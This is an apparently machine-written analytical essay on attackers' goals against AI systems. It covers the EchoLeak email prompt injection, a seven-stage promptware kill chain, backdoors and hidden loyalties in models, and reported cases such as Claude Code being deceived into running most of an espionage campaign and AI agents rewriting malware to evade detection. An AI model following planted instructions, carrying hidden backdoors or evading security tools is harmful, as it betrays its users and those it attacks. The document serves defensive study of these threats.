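# What attackers ultimately want from AI systems, and how worst-case scenarios are used to argue for caution

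## Attackers, deployed AI systems and worst-case arguments

People who attack AI systems mostly want money, secrets, disruption or influence, and the system either has access to what they want or can help them get it. Their aims have also become a political question, because companies and governments defend restrictions on AI by describing the worst things an attacker might do with it. An *attacker* here is a person, group or state that deliberately uses an AI system for purposes that its operator or the law forbids. A *deployed AI system* is a model in real use, together with the data, tools and permissions its operator has given it.

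Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, searches an employee's email and files to answer questions about them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, now known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract this material by sending the employee a single email. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and it did not require them to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of its type in an AI product in commercial use, though it was Aim Security's researchers who extracted the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before anyone published it, and reported no evidence that an attacker had used it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National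 Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

If someone hostile had found the flaw first, they could have sent much the same email whatever they wanted, but their next move would have depended on their goal. An attacker who wanted a password might have the assistant look for messages that contain one, which is the example of a malicious request in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Another might want the company's money. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported that the security vendor Barracuda had described an invoice email with a hidden passage telling the recipient's AI assistant to list a change of the supplier's payment details as a priority task. Barracuda presented this as a real example but didn't say how common such emails are. A foreign intelligence service might want only to read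 years of correspondence without anyone ever noticing. An attacker whose real target was one of the company's customers could use the assistant to reach them. Researchers have shown in an experiment that an email assistant can copy an attacker's instructions into the messages it drafts, and so carry them to new recipients.

### Exploit, intermediate goal and end goal

The email in these examples is the *exploit*, the act that takes advantage of a weakness. The password is an *intermediate goal*, something the attacker wants because it helps with a later step. The money is an *end goal*, what the attacker finally wants. The correspondence is an end goal for the intelligence service, but it might be an intermediate goal for a fraudster who reads it only to learn how the finance director writes.

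In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) divide such an attack into seven steps. The first gets malicious instructions into the system, and the last is what they call "actions on objective", such as data theft, financial fraud or effects in the physical world. Some steps in between matter only for what they make possible, such as *persistence*, which means that the attacker's influence outlasts a single session. The researchers break the attack into steps because they think that current language models cannot keep malicious instructions out, so a defender should assume that the first step will succeed and try to stop a later one.

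*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey, sorts attackers' goals in a similar way. It lists seven and divides them into "enablers", such as wider access and persistence, and "outcomes", such as data theft, fraud and running up the victim's bills. Making the system give wrong or forbidden output can be either. The division is useful, but it counts data theft as an outcome even when the data is an access key, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is more careful about a comparable case, describing the extraction of a model's inner workings as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Whether a given theft is a step or the end goal depends on what the thief wants, and a technical description of the theft usually won't settle that. For example, every stage of the EchoLeak exploit is on record, but there is no hostile end goal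 to report, because its only known users wanted Microsoft to fix it.

### Misuse, compromise and attacks on the model itself

In *misuse*, an attacker uses an AI system as a tool against other people, for example by having a chatbot write scam letters. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish and concluded that attackers use language models mostly to speed up work they already do, and rarely for new kinds of attack. It also describes an exception from July 2026, JadePuffer, which it calls the first documented ransomware operation (locking up a victim's data and demanding payment) that a language model carried out entirely. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and *jailbreaking* means getting a model past those refusals.

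In a *compromise*, the attacker gains influence over an AI system that someone else relies on. EchoLeak is a compromise that uses *prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the system reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably distinguishes them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can persuade to use its authority on their behalf. The agency also considers it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

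How much harm a confused deputy can do depends on its permissions. *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line, have many permissions. The security company Check Point demonstrated a flaw in ChatGPT's agents, which OpenAI has since fixed. An attacker could steal more with each application the victim had linked to the account, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. According to a 2026 report by Menlo, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email, and 20% to their financial accounts.

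An attacker can also compromise an AI system without trying to extract anything from it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that attackers' objectives are shifting from access and data theft towards manipulating what the system produces, for instance by overwhelming its operators with false alarms or slowing it until it is useless. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue from published examples and their own experience. This evidence makes the aim plausible but does not establish how many attackers have adopted it.

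Misuse and compromise endanger different people and require different defences. A model's refusals are a defence against a swindler who asks for help with a fraud. They do much less to protect the owner of a hijacked office assistant, because the attacker may only need it to do ordinary tasks, such as fetching a file or summarising an invoice. Misuse and compromise can also occur in the same operation. Schneier and colleagues make jailbreaking the second step of their attack chain because an attacker who has got instructions into someone else's assistant may still have to overcome its refusals.

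Some attackers target the model itself rather than one installation of it, and stealing a model has different consequences from altering it. Theft means copying the *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. A thief can then run the model without the developer monitoring it, so theft mainly enables misuse. Anyone may download an *open-weight* model, so misusing one requires no theft. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that releasing weights openly is irreversible because the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copies.

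Altering a model compromises everyone who later relies on it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that this danger gets too little attention compared with theft. Its main present-day example is the *backdoor*, hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only under a chosen condition. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs for everyone except a government department. In the longer term, Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations without any trigger. They think current models are not yet capable enough to have one.

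### The attackers

Criminal groups want money, and the more professional ones operate as service providers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). States want intelligence and what the same work calls "pre-positioning", access gained in advance for use in a later conflict. Insiders already have legitimate access and act out of grievance, ideology or greed, or because a foreign service has recruited them. Terrorist organisations want political effect, and Banerjee and Aarne credit them with limited budgets and moderate skills at best. Lone individuals have all sorts of motives, and one person can achieve a surprising amount. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Commercial manipulators want customers. *Behavioral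 Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) found add-ons for AI agents with undisclosed billing, hidden referral earnings or deceptive promotion, though these made up only 27 of the 163,754 irregularities it classified.

These labels describe motives, and they overlap (the recruited insider also works for a state). To describe ability, which the labels barely cover, many authors use a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It grades operations in five tiers, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier, for example, covers operations by one person proficient in information security with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend.

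AI developers are often vaguer about which attackers they fear. Zhang collected every description of an attacker who might use AI for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Magic describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others say only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three of the twelve describe no attacker. A test of whether a model is dangerous in the hands of a "low-skilled actor" is hard to interpret if the developer hasn't said what such a person knows.

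A list of what attackers could do is a poor guide to what they will do, because they may have no reason to do some of it. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal groups off their list of likely tamperers because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. They concede that criminals might profit by biasing the models that investors consult and then trading on the result, but consider this too uncertain to be worth the effort. Their argument rests on incentives, so a single profitable case would weaken it.

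### The four claims in a worst-case argument

A *worst-case scenario* describes a chain of events that ends in the most severe harm thought possible, and its author offers it as a reason for action. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with one, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers tamper with a widely used coding model, and they go on to recommend four measures to the US government. To get from the story to the measures, any argument of this form needs four claims:

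1. Someone wants the outcome.
2. The AI system gives them means they lacked.
3. Defences fail, and so does recovery.
4. The precaution is worth its cost.

The first three form a chain, which is less likely to hold than it seems. If, purely for illustration, each link has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 30% per link, the chance falls below 3%. Adding vivid detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but, if anything, less likely. However, many different chains can end in the same disaster, so showing that one is implausible does not eliminate the risk. To cover these different routes, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists kinds of attacker, target and sequence of events, then examines the combinations. Some can be ruled out quickly because, for example,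 hobby hackers are generally unable to attack critical infrastructure.

Someone might cite EchoLeak to argue that companies should bar AI assistants from reading outside email, because a hostile state could use a similar flaw to copy the correspondence of every company that uses one.

The first claim, that somebody wants to steal the letters, is easy to support because states have always spied. The most direct evidence is documented cases and counts of real attacks. For outcomes that nobody has yet attempted with AI, the closest substitute is the historical record of what groups seeking those outcomes tried by other means. A *threat model*, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would harm, identifies possible attackers and goals to check against this evidence. EchoLeak is not evidence for this claim, because no attacker is known to have used it. The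 claim would need far more support if the feared outcome were mass death instead of stolen letters, because fewer people want mass death.

The second claim is about *uplift*, how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success over what they could do without it. A related term, *marginal risk*, is the risk a system adds to what existing tools and knowledge already make possible. For compromise, the uplift can be obvious. EchoLeak, for example, let an outsider with an email account see internal files. For misuse, measuring uplift takes experiments, ideally trials that compare a group using a model with a similar group working without it. Zhang warns that the results depend heavily on who takes part, for how long and on what tasks. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI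 system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In an uplift trial, for instance, a model that gave the testers little help might give more to someone better at using it.

EchoLeak is mixed evidence on defences and recovery. Copilot had several safeguards against this kind of email, and the researchers got past all of them. But Microsoft was able to fix the flaw on its own servers about four months after the discovery, without customers having to act. Four months is a long time if a spy finds the flaw first, but it is far from a permanent catastrophe. The most relevant evidence would be attacks on systems with their defences switched on, and records of how long real incidents lasted and how much repairs cost. Scenarios that depend on recovery failing are more plausible for open-weight models, because the developer has no central server to fix. Constructed scenarios can show how failures might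 combine, but not how often they would. Forecasts estimate the likelihood of the whole sequence of failures, so weak evidence about any step makes them less reliable.

No demonstration of an attack can establish the fourth claim, which needs evidence about whether similar restrictions worked, what burdens they imposed and who bore them. It also needs a view on how much proof to demand before acting, which is a dispute about decision rules rather than computers. Reddy and Gujral admit that an assistant with less access to outside mail would miss some relevant information, and for many firms answering outside mail is most of the job. Less burdensome measures exist, but each addresses a particular attacker goal. Barracuda recommends that a human approve payments and changes to suppliers' details, which would stop the invoice fraud but cause a short delay. It would not stop the intelligence service,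 because that attack doesn't involve a payment request.

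## What attackers could want: threat models and lists of goals

Researchers can work out what an attacker might want from an AI system before anyone has attacked it. They list what the system holds and can do, then ask what someone could gain by stealing, corrupting or disabling each item. For AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun name four things worth protecting: the sensitive data an agent can read, the passwords and keys it holds, the machines it runs on, and its correct behaviour. They also distinguish five kinds of attacker by their access to the agent: an ordinary outsider, someone who controls a web page or document that the agent reads, someone who tampers with a component before the owner installs it, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service that the agent trusts.

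For a hotel booking assistant that can read guests' card details and issue refunds, an analyst would quickly identify the risks of stolen card numbers, false refunds and a booking desk that stops working. The method's main advantage is that it can find such risks before any attack has happened. Its weakness is that it starts from the system and sorts attackers into five kinds by their access, so a thief and a spy who control the same web page count as one kind. Goals that don't involve harming the hotel are also easy to miss. For example, a guest could get the assistant to write scam letters to strangers, which would cost the hotel almost nothing.

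### Three classifications of attackers' goals

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks written for NIST, defines an attacker's goals as the system properties the attacker wants to violate. For systems that make predictions, such as spam filters, these properties are availability, integrity and privacy. In a presentation, Vassilev explains the corresponding goals as disrupting access to the model, causing incorrect output and learning about its training data. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the classification adds misuse. Prompt injection appears under all four headings, so discovering one isn't enough to identify the attacker's goal.

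Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven goals, which come closer to motives because they include fraud. They treat tampering with components as a means to an outcome rather than an outcome itself, whereas NIST's index lists supply-chain attacks alongside the properties that attacks violate.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 objectives, defined as attackers' "ultimate goals or motives". A few, such as sabotage, surveillance and model theft, fit that definition, but most do not. Jailbreaking is listed as an objective, and the only technique listed for achieving it is also called jailbreaking. Impersonation is another objective, but attackers hardly ever impersonate an AI agent for its own sake. A third, "multi-modal risks", covers attacks that exploit combinations of text, images and sound, so it describes the input rather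 than the attacker's goal. The list is more useful for its practical purpose of helping companies choose what to test. For example, a bank worried about tampered messages between its AI agents can look up that objective and find the techniques to try.

The three classifications treat model theft and persistence differently. Cisco's lists model theft as an objective, NIST's puts it under privacy for predictive systems, and the seven goals leave it out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat persistence as an enabler, while Chang and colleagues treat it as an ultimate goal. NIST's index has no heading for persistence and lists only some techniques that can produce it, such as backdoors.

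Some of the most serious end goals barely appear in these lists. None of NIST's properties covers financial gain, and Cisco's list includes fraud only as a technique under "system misuse". If an attacker slanted a chatbot towards one political candidate, NIST's scheme would class this as an integrity violation, just as it would if the attacker made the chatbot give the wrong train times. Chang and colleagues include disinformation, but as one of 25 types of harmful content, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, profanity and unauthorised legal advice. The seven goals don't mention mass harm, and none of the three classifications includes seizing political power. Vassilev and colleagues state that theirs is not meant to be exhaustive. These gaps are understandable in documents written mainly for people who protect a particular system, but they make the lists a poor starting point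 for arguments about catastrophe.

### The seven stages of the kill chain

A list of goals doesn't show how an attacker gets from one to the next. The kill chain of Schneier and colleagues does, for what they call "promptware", meaning prompts that work like malicious software. Its seven stages are:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker types instructions in or plants them in something the model reads.
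2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak overcomes the model's training to refuse. An attacker who wants only what the assistant would do anyway can skip this.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The planted instructions make the model find out which files, tools and connected services it can reach. Burglars usually do this before breaking in, but here it happens afterwards. It is unnecessary if the attacker already knows the system.
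4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive the end of the session.
5. **Command and control.** The assistant fetches new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can direct it remotely.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or people.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker steals data, moves money, operates a physical device or does whatever else they came for.

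Persistence is weaker when an attacker's instructions sit in a stored email or calendar invitation, where they take effect only when the assistant retrieves that item. It is stronger when they sit in the assistant's long-term memory, which the assistant loads into every conversation.

Without persistence, the attacker gets one try and has to write the instructions before knowing what the victim will ask the assistant or which files it will open. Schneier and colleagues call an attack of this kind a nuisance. With persistence, the attacker gets another try whenever the victim uses the assistant, and the assistant keeps reading new material. Command and control then lets the attacker change plans. Someone who began by collecting names might learn that the victim approves payments and switch to fraud, or they could hand the access to another group with a different goal. The combination turns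 a single attack into a campaign, but remote control needs persistence first, since otherwise there is nothing left to direct once the session ends. Because of this dependence, clearing the assistant's memory can end the campaign, as can stopping it from fetching instructions from unknown sites.

Schneier and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 research demonstrations and real incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in the abstract that at least 21 of them covered four or more stages. They give the number as 15 in the introduction, but their table of cases supports the higher figure. Attacks in 2023 covered two or three stages, and some later ones covered five. The full seven-stage campaign is plausible because different people have shown its steps separately, but none of the 36 cases covered all seven, and only two included command and control.

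The final stage also includes outcomes that are not end goals. For most attackers, running their own code on the victim's machine would be the start of a new attack. Schneier and colleagues describe it as the most severe class of outcome, but they also point out that it can be used this way.

### End goals by attacker, duration and secrecy

None of these schemes sorts goals by who holds them, how long they take, or what an attacker would lose if discovered. Those differences matter to a defender, and many of them follow from what each goal requires. The entries below are inferred from those requirements, not measured.

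| End goal | Who mainly wants it | Time needed | Need for secrecy | Loss if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Criminals, some insiders | Minutes for one payment, weeks for a larger fraud | Until the money has moved; extortion requires the victim to know | The access, perhaps the proceeds, and liberty if police can reach them |
| Espionage | States, some commercial rivals | Months or years | Throughout, and preferably afterwards | The source of information; the victim may also feed it false material |
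| Sabotage | States, aggrieved insiders, terrorists | Minutes to carry out, sometimes years to prepare | During preparation | The prepared access, with a risk of retaliation |
| Influence | States, political groups, commercial manipulators | Weeks to years | About who is behind it, since the message has to reach people | Credibility with the audience |
| Computing power | Criminals | As long as possible, because each day pays | Until the victim notices the bill | The access, and little else |
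| A copy of the model | States, rival developers | Until the copying finishes | Mainly during the copying | Little, if the copy is complete |
| Lasting control | States, insiders at a developer | Years | Throughout | Almost everything invested |
| Mass harm | Very few groups and individuals | Months or years of preparation | Until the attack | The plan, and liberty or life |

Goals that take longer to achieve give defenders more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each week of noticing an intruder. A fraud that takes one week goes unnoticed 99% of the time, but a spy who needs two years goes unnoticed only about 35% of the time (0.99 to the power of 104). So a spy has good reason to take little at a time, while a fraudster can take less care to stay hidden.

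Secrecy also distorts the evidence. Victims almost always know about ransomware because the attacker has to ask for payment, but successful espionage may never be discovered. If investigators find many extortion cases and few cases of lasting control, the gap partly reflects what attackers want and partly what they manage to hide, and it's hard to say how much each contributes. This isn't a reason to assume that hidden attacks are common, because there would also be no recorded cases if nobody attempted them.

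The threat of punishment also deters some attackers more than others. Someone who steals computing power loses little when the victim shuts them out, and can try another company. A state that has spent years getting a backdoor into a widely used model could lose it everywhere if anyone discovers it once, which is a reason to use it rarely. Punishment may not deter an attacker who wants mass death and doesn't expect to survive. In that case, the best opportunity to stop them is during their long preparation.

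Lasting control is hard to place in a list of attackers' goals because it is usually a means to another goal. A spy wants it to get documents, and a saboteur wants it to be able to act on the day of the attack. It becomes an end goal when the attacker wants the power to decide later how to use the system, as with a model that has a secret loyalty to the attacker.

### One coding assistant, three end goals

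Coding assistants are attractive targets because they can run programs and often have access to passwords. They account for seven of the 21 cases from 2025 and early 2026 that Schneier and colleagues examined.

In an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a developer asks an assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has planted an instruction in the project's description, and the assistant follows it, downloading and running the attacker's program. Suppose the developer works for a company that makes payroll software. As with EchoLeak, the attacker would break in the same way whatever their goal.

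A criminal who wants money might copy the key to the company's cloud account and use it to mine cryptocurrency on rented machines at the company's expense. This doesn't require continued control of the assistant, because the copied key works without it. The company cancels the key when the next bill or an alert about unusual spending arrives, but the criminal keeps whatever the machines have already earned.

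A spy would leave the cloud account alone, since a sudden bill might start an investigation. The spy wants to know who is on the customers' payrolls, which could reveal the staff of a defence contractor. Persistence is essential because the assistant has to keep copying a little at a time as the developer opens new files. Command and control is valuable because the spy can't know in advance which customers will be of interest. If the copying is discovered, the spy loses the source of data and the contractor learns that someone has been looking.

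A saboteur targets the product. They have the assistant add a subtle weakness to the payroll software, then wait for the company to send it to customers in an ordinary update. According to Schneier and colleagues, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated that an assistant could insert a backdoor that passes human review. Once the update is out, the attacker no longer needs the assistant. Even if the company deleted the assistant and changed every password, customers would still be running the weakened software, which the saboteur could use months later to stop several thousand people from being paid.

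An investigator who finds and removes the planted instruction therefore still has to check the spending, the outgoing data and the recent code changes, because each could be the only trace of a different attacker. For the same reason, a spending limit would have stopped only the criminal.

### What a threat model leaves open

These lists include a goal because somebody can describe a way to reach it. They don't give frequencies, so a false refund and years of hidden control get equal space. For some goals, researchers have done little to test whether the described method works. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of threats to AI agents, then looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and published material such as code or prompts. Most of this evidence concerned attacks on an agent's reasoning, memory or tools,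 usually with one agent working alone. There was less coverage of attacks that persist or develop over a long period, which a spy or someone seeking lasting control would need. Baek and colleagues caution that their finding describes the studies they selected, not all research.

One alternative is to list only what attackers are known to have done. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, mostly does this. Chang and colleagues count its reliance on documented attacks as a limitation because it leaves out scenarios that haven't happened yet. But that reliance is an advantage for a company deciding what to defend against this year.

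### Whether real attackers resemble the ones in threat models

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that academic research on attacking machine learning has diverged from what attackers do. A *gradient* measures how much each small change to an input would shift a model's output. Researchers can use it to calculate a barely visible alteration that makes an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The calculation normally requires access to the model's inner workings, which most attackers don't have. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that attackers instead use simple tactics to get around AI systems, and that this is why companies have not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

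Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

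This is partly because a model is rarely the only obstacle. In their case study, Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past them all. The spammer also gets no immediate feedback to learn from. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. Smith and Ingram, who cite Apruzzese and colleagues, add that an attacker who has already broken into the surrounding computers can often reach the same objectives more easily than by attacking the model mathematically.

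The other part is the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Attack papers usually counted queries to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to fool a phishing detector, the winners needed only 320 queries but were the last team to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include money and effort, and to reflect the fact that real attackers have broader objectives than fooling a model.

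This is good evidence about filters and detectors in 2022, but its authors don't claim that it settles the matter. They write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)", about whether real attackers compute gradients. An incident database is also more likely to contain attacks that someone noticed. The complaint about gradients doesn't apply to prompt injection, which an attacker can write in ordinary English, but the argument about cost still does. Someone who wants to divert a supplier's payment could plant instructions for the company's AI assistant, or could phone the accounts department and pretend to be the supplier. As long as the phone call works, the fact that prompt injection is possible is a weak reason to expect attackers to use it.

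Defenders reply that if companies block the simple methods, attackers who still want the money have a reason to try harder ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concedes that real attackers may not compute gradients, and assumes that they would instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best. On this view, the academic attack approximates what a patient attacker could do with cruder tools. That is a reasonable way to test a defence, but the paper doesn't show that attackers have adopted this behaviour. The economics that Apruzzese and colleagues emphasise supports both sides, since attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and a new defence can change which method that is.

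The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular defence than in general, because some precautions take far fewer resources than others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that watch networks for intruders, and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are resource-intensive there and bring little benefit. By contrast, removing a coding assistant's access to passwords it never uses takes almost no effort, and is worth doing even against a goal that no attacker has yet pursued.

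## Documented cases of attackers using or seizing AI systems

A case report is better evidence of an attacker's goal than a list of possible goals, because it records what someone actually tried to do. Most reports come from AI developers, who can see what an attacker asked a model to do, or from security companies, which find attackers' tools online and clean up after break-ins. Many of the cases below come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can show that attackers pursue a goal, but not how many do. The "GTG" numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups it has caught abusing AI.

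### Espionage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and spent ten days investigating. It concluded that GTG-1002, a group backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, the attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks to hide what they were doing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic also said that only a small number of the break-ins succeeded and that Claude sometimes made up passwords.

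The 80% to 90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work, not how much worse they would have done without AI. Outsiders could check very little of the account. In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how the company had discovered the attack, how it knew that China was behind it, and which agencies and companies were among the 30 targets. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution at that point, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called it "unfounded speculation". Press coverage also made the campaign sound more successful than Anthropic had claimed. The Fox article's subheading says that Claude Code infiltrated 30 organisations, but the text says that only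 a few attempts succeeded.

The evidence is better for GTG-20006, a Russian operation in Anthropic's 2026 report, because what its members took makes their goal fairly clear. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. They also tampered with at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

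People chose each target in this operation, but AI did much of the other work, from setting up phishing sites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the product missed it. Detection used to slow spies down because they had to build new tools. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden to defenders, "at least in theory". Microsoft had described the hotel method in its own report in July 2026, so part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic. Anthropic also published technical traces that other companies can look for in their networks, and says its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group.

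GTG-10007's motive is less clear. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. They extracted student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Thirteen AI agents collected foreign military and government publications on a schedule, and others searched security products for unknown flaws. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Such flaws would be useful to a spy, but they could also impress an employer or sell for a good price.

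### Extortion and fraud

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a case, GTG-2002, in which a single criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The criminal usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally more. Claude analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned details such as the number of employees.

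Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. Seventeen victims in a month makes that plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them paid, and the ransom notes in its report are simulations. The report is good evidence that the criminal wanted money and asked an AI system for help at nearly every step, but weaker evidence that the method was profitable.

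The extortion cases in Anthropic's 2026 report are larger and involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. An affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The operators also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies it was also extorting.

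The operators claimed that at one energy company they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Such access would be very useful to a saboteur, but Anthropic doesn't report that the operators tried to use it for anything except extortion. If the claim is true, someone arguing from worst cases could fairly cite the incident as evidence that attackers can get this kind of access, but not that these operators wanted to cause blackouts.

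Attackers can also want money to fund another goal. According to Anthropic, North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, although they seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without it. Their salaries were meant to help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. An employer who discovered the fraud might never learn what the money was for.

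### Mass break-ins with AI agents

In the autumn of 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, a free program for coordinating AI agents, that malicious hackers were using. This let him watch a Chinese-speaking hacker at work. Starting on 25 September, the hacker set agents to work on online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. NDTV carried the Reuters report of 19 October under the title *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

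Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of AI processing, or about $50 for each successful break-in and $4 for each site tried. The estimate covers only the use of the models. The cost matters for Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. At $4 a site, it can be worth attacking a small shop that a human hacker would have ignored.

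This case has better independent support than most. Reuters itself reviewed the hacker's activity and identified victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. The companies' responses suggest that some of the break-ins were minor. SharkNinja said that the affected site held only product support information, and Deere had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to steal money later. The pursuit of access is well documented, but the plan to steal money is an inference. Two other hackers he observed went after money more directly. One stole a large quantity of credit card data, and the other tried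 to have AI agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a further step in automation on 16 November. Google's analysts had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system studied security updates to popular web applications to find the flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks without a human. The server also held data stolen from victims. Notes in a configuration file were in Russian. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, a choice of targets that could fit theft, espionage or propaganda.

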